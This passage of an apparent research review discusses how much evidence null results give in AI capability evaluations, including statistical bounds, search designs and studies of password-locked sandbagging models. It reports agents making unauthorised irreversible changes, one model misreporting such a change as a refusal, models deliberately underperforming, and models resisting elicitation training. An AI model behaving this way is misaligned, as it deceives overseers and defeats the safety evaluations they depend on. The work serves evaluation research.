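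Solving for n gives the number of clean trials needed to bring the ratio down to a target τ:

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]

| Effect on the odds of danger | 1% versus 0.5% | 0.1% versus 0.05% | 0.01% versus 0.005% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Cut tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Cut a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

Kaur bases the target on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If deploying a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the prior odds are even, the evaluator needs to cut the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of 100. Kaur takes 100,000 trials as the feasible maximum for a benchmark. With that many, a null result cannot halve the odds if the dangerous rate is below about 1 in 70,000. Agent runs cost far more than prompts, and with 1,000 runs the same limit is about 1 in 700.

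These numbers assume that an acceptable model produces harmful outputs half as often as a dangerous one. In capability evaluations the alternative is often that the model can't do the task at all, so p₀ is zero. The ratio is then (1 − p₁)ⁿ, and the evaluator needs about half as many trials.

Kaur calculates that if a dangerous model produces harmful outputs at a rate of 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful output. Both results are evidence of safety, so the comparison doesn't show that a clean benchmark can outweigh a demonstrated failure. The dangerous model would produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts, so seeing only one favours the acceptable model and cuts the odds of danger almost sevenfold. Whether a model can produce an output at all is a separate question in Kaur's analysis. There, a single reproduced success is close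 to conclusive, and a genuine one refutes a claim of inability regardless of the number of clean runs.

### Searches that would also fail on a capable model

Kaur then extends the formula to any elicitation method, replacing the two harm rates with q₁, the chance that the procedure succeeds on a dangerous model, and q₀, the chance that it succeeds on an acceptable one. If a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single failure cuts the odds that the model is dangerous ninefold. If it succeeds against 90% of both, a failure leaves the odds unchanged. The evidence depends on the difference between the two rates, so a high attack success rate doesn't show that a procedure is informative.

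The opposite case is more relevant to capability searches. In the ten-factor example, if the behaviour needs two or more factors changed together, a capable model fails every run under strict OFAT, just as an incapable one does. Both success rates are zero, so the likelihood ratio is 1ⁿ = 1 and the null result provides no evidence at any sample size.

The table shows the chance that a capable model fails all 300 runs of each search. Since an incapable model always fails them all, these percentages are also the likelihood ratios.

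| Factors needed (m) | 300 runs over 11 OFAT configurations | 300 random configurations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| 2 | 100% | Almost 0% |
| 3 | 100% | Almost 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 100% | 84% |

In practice, nobody knows m beforehand. Suppose the evaluator thinks that a capable model is equally likely to need 1, 2, 3, 5 or 10 factors. Averaging each column gives a likelihood ratio of 0.80 for OFAT and 0.17 for random configurations. A null OFAT search would then lower a 50% probability that the model is capable to 44%, and a null random search would lower it to 14%. The OFAT result has some value because it rules out a behaviour that needs only one change. Further OFAT runs add nothing after that, but further random configurations keep lowering the probability of a behaviour that needs ten factors.

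Real evaluators don't know q₁ either, but they can measure it by running the same search on a model that has the ability. Kaur calls this a positive control and says that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their procedure succeeds on them. If ten searches on reference models all find the ability, the zero-success formula applied to the misses gives a 95% lower bound on q₁ of 74%. If we also assume that a model without the ability never registers a success, a search that finds nothing in the target then cuts the odds that it has the ability by a factor of at least 3.9. These control searches can be fairly short, since each can stop at its first success.

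The reference model must be hard to elicit in the same way as the target might be. A reference model that succeeds as soon as it gets a command line would make OFAT look perfect, but OFAT would still miss an ability that needs both a command line and a large token budget. Kaur also warns that q₁ will be too high if the target behaves differently when it recognises a test.

Evaluators will also overstate the evidence if they enter each run of an adaptive search into the formula as an independent trial. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, adjusting each in light of the last, has completed one campaign, which counts as one trial. A replication means starting again with a different person or random seed and no shared notes. The same applies to adaptive OFAT and prompt optimisers.

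### Agents that cause damage only sometimes

Many safety audits run each test once. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) measured what a single run misses when agents have permission to change a company's records. Nine models attempted 20 tasks in simulated customer-service and IT systems over 2,128 runs. After each run, a program compared the final database with the original and recorded any unauthorised, irreversible change as damage.

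No model caused damage on every run of any task. Across 13 model-task pairs that produced damage, a single run showed no damage 80% of the time on average. The figure was 57.5% for five pairs from models that Khurdi had held back for confirmation, but Khurdi doesn't count this as confirmation because it fell short of the eight-pair minimum set in advance. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, caused damage in 5 of 32 attempts at a task where it needed a board's approval before changing a system. An audit with one run would miss that damage 84% of the time, and an auditor would need about 18 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

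Khurdi designed the tasks to produce damage at intermediate rates, so the 80% doesn't describe ordinary office work. The way pairs were selected probably also makes single audits look better than they are. A pair entered the main group only if at least one of its eight runs caused damage, so no pair could have a measured miss rate above 87.5%. A pair that causes damage in 1% of runs would have shown none in eight runs, and so been left out, 92% of the time.

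The scoring was as important as the repeats. In 12 of 16 runs, Llama 3.3 70B made the unapproved change while saying it had refused, so anyone grading the transcript would have recorded a safe refusal. The simulator's own checks also passed 18 of the 20 damaging runs by the held-back models on this task. An upper bound calculated from zero successes assumes the scorer catches every event. If it catches only one in ten, as those checks did, 300 clean runs bound the true rate at about 10% instead of 1%. Capability evaluators face the same problem when a grader overlooks a working solution because it isn't in the expected format.

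Repeated runs of the same task also tend to agree, so they are less informative than the same number of runs on different tasks. The intra-class correlation measures this agreement from 0, for independent runs, to 1, for runs of a task that always match. Khurdi estimates it at 0.21 across the held-back and frontier models. For an evaluator with 300 clean runs, ten on each of 30 tasks, that correlation raises the 95% bound from 1.0% to about 1.9%. This calculation uses the beta-binomial model Kaur recommends for this purpose, which lets the success rate vary between tasks.

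### Variation that confidence intervals leave out

Evaluators often report a confidence interval calculated from the spread of results across test questions, using one prompt and one grader. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows that such intervals can be much too narrow, and that adding questions makes them less reliable.

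Adding questions reduces the error from the choice of questions, but not the error from using one prompt for all of them. Suppose results vary between questions with a standard deviation of 40 points, and wording shifts the overall score with a standard deviation of 3 points. A nominal 95% confidence interval from 100 questions contains the average score over all wordings 88% of the time. With 1,000 questions this falls to 55%, and with 10,000 to 20%, because the interval narrows around a score that the wording still shifts by a few points.

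Messing had three language models judge whether 141 AI responses were safe, using five wordings of the instructions, three temperatures and eight repeats, for a total of 50,760 judgements. Intervals that ignored these choices covered the true value 80% of the time, compared with 93% for intervals that accounted for them. When the models instead rated political ideology on a scale, coverage was 49% for intervals that ignored the choices and 93% for those that accounted for them.

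In the safety study, 44% of the variance came from judges disagreeing about particular responses, while prompt wording and temperature each accounted for less than 5%. The prompts were instructions to the judges, not to the models under test, and an AI had written them as rephrasings of the same request. The result therefore doesn't show that elicitation prompts hardly matter. Messing treats the estimates for wording as lower bounds.

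The finding about judges applies to capability tests whose grading needs judgement, such as deciding whether a laboratory protocol would work. An evaluator who gets a null result can have a second and third judge grade the saved transcripts without running the agent again. If one judge finds successes where another found none, the null result depends on the choice of judge.

Messing's method for correcting the intervals needs variation in the scores, and a null result has none. If every run scores zero, the estimated effects of prompts, temperatures and judges are also zero, even though they might be large on a task that the model sometimes completes. Evaluators would have to measure these effects on easier tasks and assume that they also apply to the harder one.

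### Wording a negative claim

Kaur looked at nine public documents from AI developers and found only one result that gave exact counts of both harmful outputs and trials. None of the documents reported how strongly repeated trials agreed. Kaur's reporting template includes the counts and the level of agreement, along with the elicitation procedure, the definition of a trial and the success rate on a positive control. For a capability search, the report should also describe the space of configurations and how the evaluator sampled it.

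*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for evaluating AI systems, gives an example of a properly limited claim. An evaluator raised no false alarms on 20 components, which puts the upper limit on its false-alarm rate at 13.9%, below the preset tolerance of 20%. The paper restricts the claim to components sampled in the same way.

A negative claim about the ten-factor space could read as follows, with invented results:

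> We tested whether a version of the model that does not refuse can complete the attack on our practice network without human help. We varied ten factors at two levels each: prompt (plain or stepwise), worked examples (none or five), command line (off or on), web browser (off or on), scaffold (stops or summarises when memory is full), second model as critic (no or yes), token budget (2.5 or 50 million), reasoning effort (low or high), submissions (one or ten) and fine-tuning on similar tasks (no or yes). We ran 32 configurations, which together include every combination of levels of any three factors, ten times each. We also made 300 uniform random draws from all 1,024 configurations and ran each draw once. None of the 620 runs completed the attack, and two graders checked every transcript. With 95% confidence, no combination of three settings is enough by itself to make the model succeed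 in more than 7.2% of runs, and the average success rate over the 1,024 configurations is below 1%. The same search found the ability in all ten reference models that have it. We make no claim about the best single configuration, about factors or levels not listed, or about other networks.

The 7.2% bound comes from the 40 runs that include any given combination of three settings, and the 1% bound comes from the 300 random draws. Both bounds assume that runs are independent and that graders miss no successes. The evaluator could use a larger design to get a bound for combinations of four settings, or add repeats to lower the 7.2%.

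A strict OFAT search supports a much shorter statement:

> We ran the baseline and each of ten single changes 27 times. None of the 297 runs succeeded. For each configuration, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is 10.5%. We did not test any two changes together.

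## Whether any black-box search can show that an ability is absent

An evaluator who samples thoroughly from 1,024 configurations still leaves nearly all possible inputs untested, because the wording of a prompt is itself a factor with an enormous number of levels. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible strings of just 20 tokens. Sceptics conclude that a black-box search can never show that an ability is absent, since an untried input may bring it out.

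*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it performs well across inputs representative of the task. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so, and a prompt is not reasonable if it effectively supplies the capability. For example, a prompt may ask the model to translate like a professional, but it may not include a French–English dictionary. One reasonable prompt that works is therefore enough to show that a model possesses a capability, whereas showing that the capability is absent requires ruling out every reasonable prompt.

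This argument applies even to simple models that are not deceptive. Any finite record of failures is consistent both with a model that lacks the ability and with one that has it only on untested inputs. Further tests leave fewer inputs untested, but they are evidence about the rest only if the model's behavior on tested inputs is related to its behavior on untested ones.

### Averages that finite tests can establish

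Wu and colleagues treat this as a mathematical question. They define a capability as a property of a model's responses over a family of tasks, such as all addition problems, rather than over a fixed set of test questions. Examples are the average error on each kind of task and the worst error on any task. Their evaluator can send any inputs and choose each one based on earlier answers, but cannot look inside the model or retrain it.

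Their answer is encouraging for averages. Suppose an evaluator wants to estimate the model's average score in each of m environments to within an error of ε. An environment is a probability distribution over test questions, such as the questions one group of users tends to ask. If the environments have nothing in common, the number of tests has to grow in proportion to m/ε², because results from one environment don't help estimate the averages in the others.

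If the environments overlap, the evaluator can draw every test from a single shared distribution q. Each result then counts towards environment i in proportion to pᵢ/q, which is how much more likely the question is in that environment than under q. To get all m estimates within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, the evaluator needs a number of tests of the order of

(1 + V) × log(m/δ) / ε²

V measures how well a single distribution q can cover all the environments. Each environment i has an average value of (pᵢ/q − 1)² over draws from q. V is the smallest value we can get for the largest of these averages by choosing q.

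The ten-factor space shows how much overlap can save. It has 45 pairs of factors, and we can assign one group of attackers to each pair. Each group always switches on its own pair and sets the other eight factors at random, so it uses a quarter of the 1,024 configurations. If q is uniform over the whole space, pᵢ/q is 4 in that quarter and 0 elsewhere. The average of (pᵢ/q − 1)² is then ¼ × 9 + ¾ × 1 = 3, so V is at most 3, however many groups there are.

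As the previous section explained, 300 random runs without a success put an upper bound of 1.0% on the average success rate over the whole space. A group that covers a quarter of the space can have an average at most four times as high, so the same 300 runs put an upper bound of 4.0% on the average for each of the 45 groups. Testing each group separately to that standard would take 74 runs per group, or 3,330 in total.

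These guarantees need no assumption about how the model works, only that it stays the same throughout. Random sampling provides the connection between tested and untested inputs that the sceptic asks for, but only for averages over distributions that the evaluator can specify.

### Exceptions that lie among the untested inputs

A claim that no input works is a worst-case claim, and for these Wu and colleagues prove an impossibility result. Suppose there are 2ⁿ possible inputs, and the evaluator wants to count the exceptions to a model's usual behaviour, to within an error of M. In their version the exceptions are wrong answers from a model that is otherwise right. In a capability search they would be successes from a model that otherwise fails, and the mathematics is the same. If the number of tests T satisfies

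T × (2M + 1) ≤ 2ⁿ / 4

then no method can achieve that accuracy with a probability of at least two thirds for every model in the class they consider.

Their proof places a block of exceptional inputs at a random position. A version with on/off factors is easier to picture. Twenty such factors make 1,048,576 configurations. Suppose one model fails in all of them, and another succeeds exactly when 13 particular factors match a secret pattern of on and off. The remaining seven factors can each be on or off, so the second model succeeds in 2⁷ = 128 configurations.

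Thirteen factors have 8,192 possible patterns, and each test tries one of them. If the secret pattern is chosen at random, 2,000 tests have at most a 24% chance of including it. If they miss it, the evaluator gets 2,000 failures from either model. Choosing the order of tests more cleverly doesn't help, because every result is the same until the search hits the pattern.

| | Model without the ability | Model with the hidden ability |
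|---|---|---|
| Configurations that succeed | 0 | 128 |
| Average success rate | 0% | 0.012% |
| Success rate of the best configuration | 0% | 100% |
| Most likely result of 2,000 random tests | All fail | All fail |
| Resulting 95% bound on the average | 0.15% | 0.15% |

Suppose the evaluator must estimate the number of successful configurations to within 60. An answer of 60 or less is wrong by at least 68 for the model with the hidden ability, and any answer above 60 is wrong by more than 60 for the model without it. The evaluator can correctly say that the average is below 0.15% for both models. But saying that no configuration works would be false for one of them, and the evaluator cannot tell from the tests which one.

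### Whether real models resemble the worst case

The theorem applies only when the tests are few compared with the inputs. It doesn't apply when an evaluator can run every configuration of a deterministic model, so a full factorial search of such a model will find an ability if any combination of the listed factors and levels elicits it.

The guarantee must also hold for every model in a class, so a single counterexample defeats it. Wu and colleagues use the class of Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates, up to a certain size. A circuit needs only two comparisons to check whether an input lies inside a block, so even small circuits can have hidden exceptions. Evaluators therefore can't avoid this result by arguing that a model is simple, and it still holds when there are more tests than gates.

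A few tests are enough to verify some classes of model. A parity function, for example, outputs whether the number of 1s in certain positions of the input is odd or even. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If an evaluator already knows that a model computes some parity function, a wrong one would pass ten random tests only once in 1,024 times.

It is unclear which of these cases a trained language model resembles. Wu and colleagues expect similar impossibility results to hold for neural networks but do not prove any. The experiments described earlier suggest that search is easier than in the worst case, since single settings such as access to tools often had large effects and many failed runs showed partial progress. But those experiments used tasks on which the models already had some success.

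Greenblatt and colleagues say that only a few natural elicitation failures are known. This is weak evidence that such failures are rare, because people know only about the hidden abilities that someone eventually elicited. To avoid this problem, researchers build models with a known ability, then test which methods find it.

### Abilities hidden behind a password

Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform well when a prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The strong models had about 7 billion parameters, and the weak one was usually Pythia-1B, with about 1 billion. The tasks included programming, mathematics, explaining errors in code, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. The researchers then tried to recover the ability without the password.

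On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on one correct demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Recovering it on MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer teaches a model much less than a full solution. Training on one subject often unlocked others too, even when each had its own password. In a small test, toy models locked from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked afterwards.

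The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from Llama-7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes, the locked model did better than Llama-7B but worse than it did with the password, however many examples the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to tell good answers from bad. This usually worked if the locked model sometimes succeeded by itself, but it worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model imitated Pythia-1B and rarely produced a correct solution to reward.

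Nobody had tried to make the locks on these models resistant to clever prompts, so the models were not a fair test of prompting. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Felix Hofstätter and colleagues compared more methods and added a lock that is harder to break. It uses circuit breaking, which trains a model so that its internal activity, as well as its answer, changes when the password is missing.

On multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, they found that prompting could bring out the locked ability with both kinds of lock, and that combining techniques helped. Activation steering, the method used in the persona experiment described earlier, did not work. On programming tasks with the harder lock, only methods that retrained the model succeeded. They recommended fine-tuning wherever possible.

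Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) complicate that advice in a follow-up, *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*. They tested several methods on Hofstätter's two kinds of model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the base version of the language model Mistral and a version trained to follow instructions. Guessing would score about 25%.

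| Method | Password, base | Password, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Prefilling (starting the model's answer for it) | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on (LoRA) | 39 | 21 | 55 | 34 |
| Adding random noise to the weights | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
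| Training adjustments to selected attention heads | 52 | 52 | 57 | 39 |

The last method, which is their own, adjusts the attention heads whose connections change most when the model underperforms. Attention heads are the components that move information between words.

Prompting beat ordinary fine-tuning by a wide margin on the password-locked models. An evaluator who tried only fine-tuning on the instruct version would have measured 18%, while prompting with five worked examples scored 51%. On the circuit-broken base model, fine-tuning scored 58%, while the worked examples barely beat guessing.

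The fine-tuning results may have been weak because the demonstrations were too few and poorly matched to the locked knowledge. Niyigaba and colleagues took their demonstrations from MMLU, although the locks concerned hazardous knowledge, and used only four in their main fine-tuning experiments. Greenblatt and colleagues had needed hundreds of examples for multiple-choice questions, and had found that training on subjects outside the lock did not work very well. Fine-tuning is thus a factor with many levels, and a bad choice of level can make it look useless.

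Fine-tuning did much better in an August 2026 comparison. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, password-locked eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Fine-tuning closed 90–103% of the gap between the models' accuracy with and without the password, while random noise closed 0–3%.

They also found a form of steering that works. It sets one measurement of the model's internal activity to the value seen when the model answers honestly, instead of nudging that activity. This closed 94–101% of the gap, and 94–99% on the two locked Mistral models that Hofstätter's team had released. In one model they examined closely, accuracy stayed at the locked level until the measurement had moved about 61% of the way to its honest value, and then jumped. An evaluator who tried only smaller changes would have seen no effect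 and might have dropped steering from the search.

However, this method needs examples of honest behaviour, which the researchers could produce in these experiments by using the password. Without the password, the method recovered only about 28% of the gap. On a circuit-broken model that Le and colleagues built themselves, every method they tried failed, and even fine-tuning recovered no more than 19%. The model still had the ability, since it scored almost normally when given the password.

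### A test in which the evaluators did not know the answer

Those researchers knew which models had hidden abilities, but the evaluators in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did not. Researchers from AISI, Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI split into two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which were locked to imitate a weaker model on some tasks. The other team had to identify which models were underperforming, and on which tests.

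The evaluators first had 160 person-hours in which they were not allowed to train the models. They read transcripts, measured internal activity, and tried worked examples and sixteen other system prompts. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three harmless models and were confident about deploying only Cedar, which had a lock that lowered its scores on many tests.

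The evaluators then had another 80 hours when they could also train the models. Fine-tuning Cedar on one correct demonstration from a stronger model raised its scores above the level it reached with its password. The evaluators now identified Cedar, but they still classified only two of the five models correctly.

The evaluators missed the other locked model, Oak, which underperformed only on hacking tasks with tools. Oak performed badly when the tool descriptions had the usual four-space indentation, but well when they were indented by two spaces. The evaluators ran out of time before they could fine-tune it on a tool task. When the researchers fine-tuned it on one afterwards, its score rose by 35 percentage points.

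The right indentation had raised it by only 13, so fine-tuning apparently taught Oak something as well as unlocking it. Fine-tuning also raised one harmless model's score on difficult science questions by 10 points. This is a problem for evaluators who want to know whether a model is hiding something, since an improvement does not prove that a lock existed. It is less of a problem for a claim that an ability is absent, where overestimating the model is the safe error. Failure after such training is stronger evidence for that claim than failure with prompts alone.

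Taylor and colleagues could not estimate how often each method succeeds because they had only ten models across a practice round and the final game, and one team of evaluators. They also warn that password locks may be easier to remove than underperformance that arises from a model's own goals or reasoning.

### Choosing which factors to list

Adding runs or improving the design of a search cannot reveal an ability if the search never tries a setting the ability needs. For example, few evaluators would think to vary indentation. Suppose a model succeeds in 60% of runs with two-space indentation and never with four, and the evaluator varies ten other factors while the software always uses four spaces. A full factorial of all 1,024 configurations, repeated 100 times, would then produce 102,400 failures. A covering array or a Morris search would do no better, because every configuration they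 can choose uses four spaces.

Adding a different kind of factor can reveal an ability that a full factorial search missed. Suppose that fine-tuning on a correct demonstration makes the same model succeed in 60% of runs, whatever the indentation. Fine-tuning is a single change from the baseline, so even a strict OFAT search of twelve configurations could include it. With five runs of that configuration, the search would have about a 99% chance of finding the ability. The evaluator would then know that the ability exists, but not what the trigger was.

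The impossibility theorem assumes that the model stays fixed while the evaluator asks questions, so it does not apply to a search that fine-tunes the model. Such a search is no longer a black-box test, and an outside evaluator therefore needs the weights or the developer's help to run it.

The design of a search still matters when fine-tuning is one of the methods tried. Oak's lock affected only hacking tasks with tools, so the evaluators had to combine tools with suitable training. Taylor and colleagues found that training on one kind of test and measuring on another helped against Cedar's broad lock but not against a narrow one like Oak's. Training Oak and Cedar not to refuse improved neither one's results, although Hofstätter's team had ranked this method next after fine-tuning on correct answers.

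Redwood Research suggests building the list more systematically. Evaluators write down the reasons a capable model might do badly, then argue that their methods remove each one. The table applies this approach to the problems described above.

| Why a capable model might fail | What to vary |
|---|---|
| It refuses the task | Safeguards, by testing a helpful-only version |
| The evaluator has not found the right prompt | Worked examples, prefilled answers, and fine-tuning on correct demonstrations |
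| An incidental detail of the software affects it | Formatting, tool descriptions and the scaffold |
| Nobody can write good demonstrations | Reinforcement learning with a reliable score |
| Imitating people does not suit its strengths | Freedom to try other strategies, with feedback on the results |

The last problem is that a model trained to copy human experts might lose a habit that helps it. In RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did. Greenblatt and colleagues add that fine-tuning does not show what a model could do with better tools or a better scaffold, so it cannot replace those factors.

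Training can also fail to reveal what a model can do. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found that models can learn to resist reinforcement learning meant to elicit an ability, although fine-tuning on example answers quickly recovered that ability.

No list of reasons why a search might fail is provably complete, but a list organised by causes is easier to criticise than a list of techniques. A reader who thinks of a new reason can check whether any factor would have addressed it, without having to guess the exact prompt or trigger.

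### Absence against specified people with specified means

Before releasing a model, developers want to know whether the people likely to misuse it could get dangerous help, which rarely requires ruling out every possible input. Redwood Research's substitution approach tests this with a red team that stands in for the attackers. In Redwood's example, a team of 100 full-time contractors would probably outnumber all the lone-wolf terrorists who might use the model, and each contractor would probably be more skilled.

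Evaluators can replace the question of whether any input elicits the ability, which depends on every untested string, with the question of how likely a certain kind of team is to find such an input. They can estimate that probability by having independent teams search. If ten teams all fail, the 95% upper bound on the chance that another team like them would succeed is 26%.

That bound is not very reassuring if there are many attackers. If each had a 5% chance of success, 50 independent attackers would have a 92% chance of at least one success. The red team therefore has to outmatch the whole group of attackers, as it does in Redwood's example. It also needs the same kinds of access. A team limited to prompts is not a fair substitute for attackers who will have the weights and can fine-tune the model.

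Comparing the red team's skill and labour with those of attackers works well for a random password, because attackers who do not know it are no better placed than the red team. But a trigger might also appear in a model's input without anyone looking for it. Oak's ability returned with two-space indentation, which ordinary software could easily produce. Redwood Research treats this as a separate problem, because the evaluator has to bound how the model will behave on the inputs it receives after release, and comparing skill and labour does not do that.

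Redwood Research also points out that a bound holds only while the deployment stays the same, because better scaffolds and training methods can make an old model more dangerous. A developer who keeps the model on secure servers can repeat the evaluation as methods improve and respond if the result changes. Once the developer publishes the weights, it can still repeat the evaluation but can't withdraw the model.

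Fine-tuning gives a reliable bound only if the training examples are about as good as the model's best work. Such examples become harder to get as models surpass the people who write or grade them. Greenblatt and colleagues saw this problem on a small scale with the Llama-7B demonstrations. They say the problem weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model to test for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber capabilities.

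The remaining limit is that much of the evidence that fine-tuning works comes from locked models, all of which developers built to underperform. A natural cause of underperformance might respond differently to training. Redwood Research thinks that success against a varied set of artificial locks would go a long way towards answering this worry, especially since it is plausible that training should easily remove a simple habit of underperforming. But researchers can check whether a method recovers performance only if they have already seen that performance, for instance by using the password, so they can't run this test for an ability that nobody has yet elicited.
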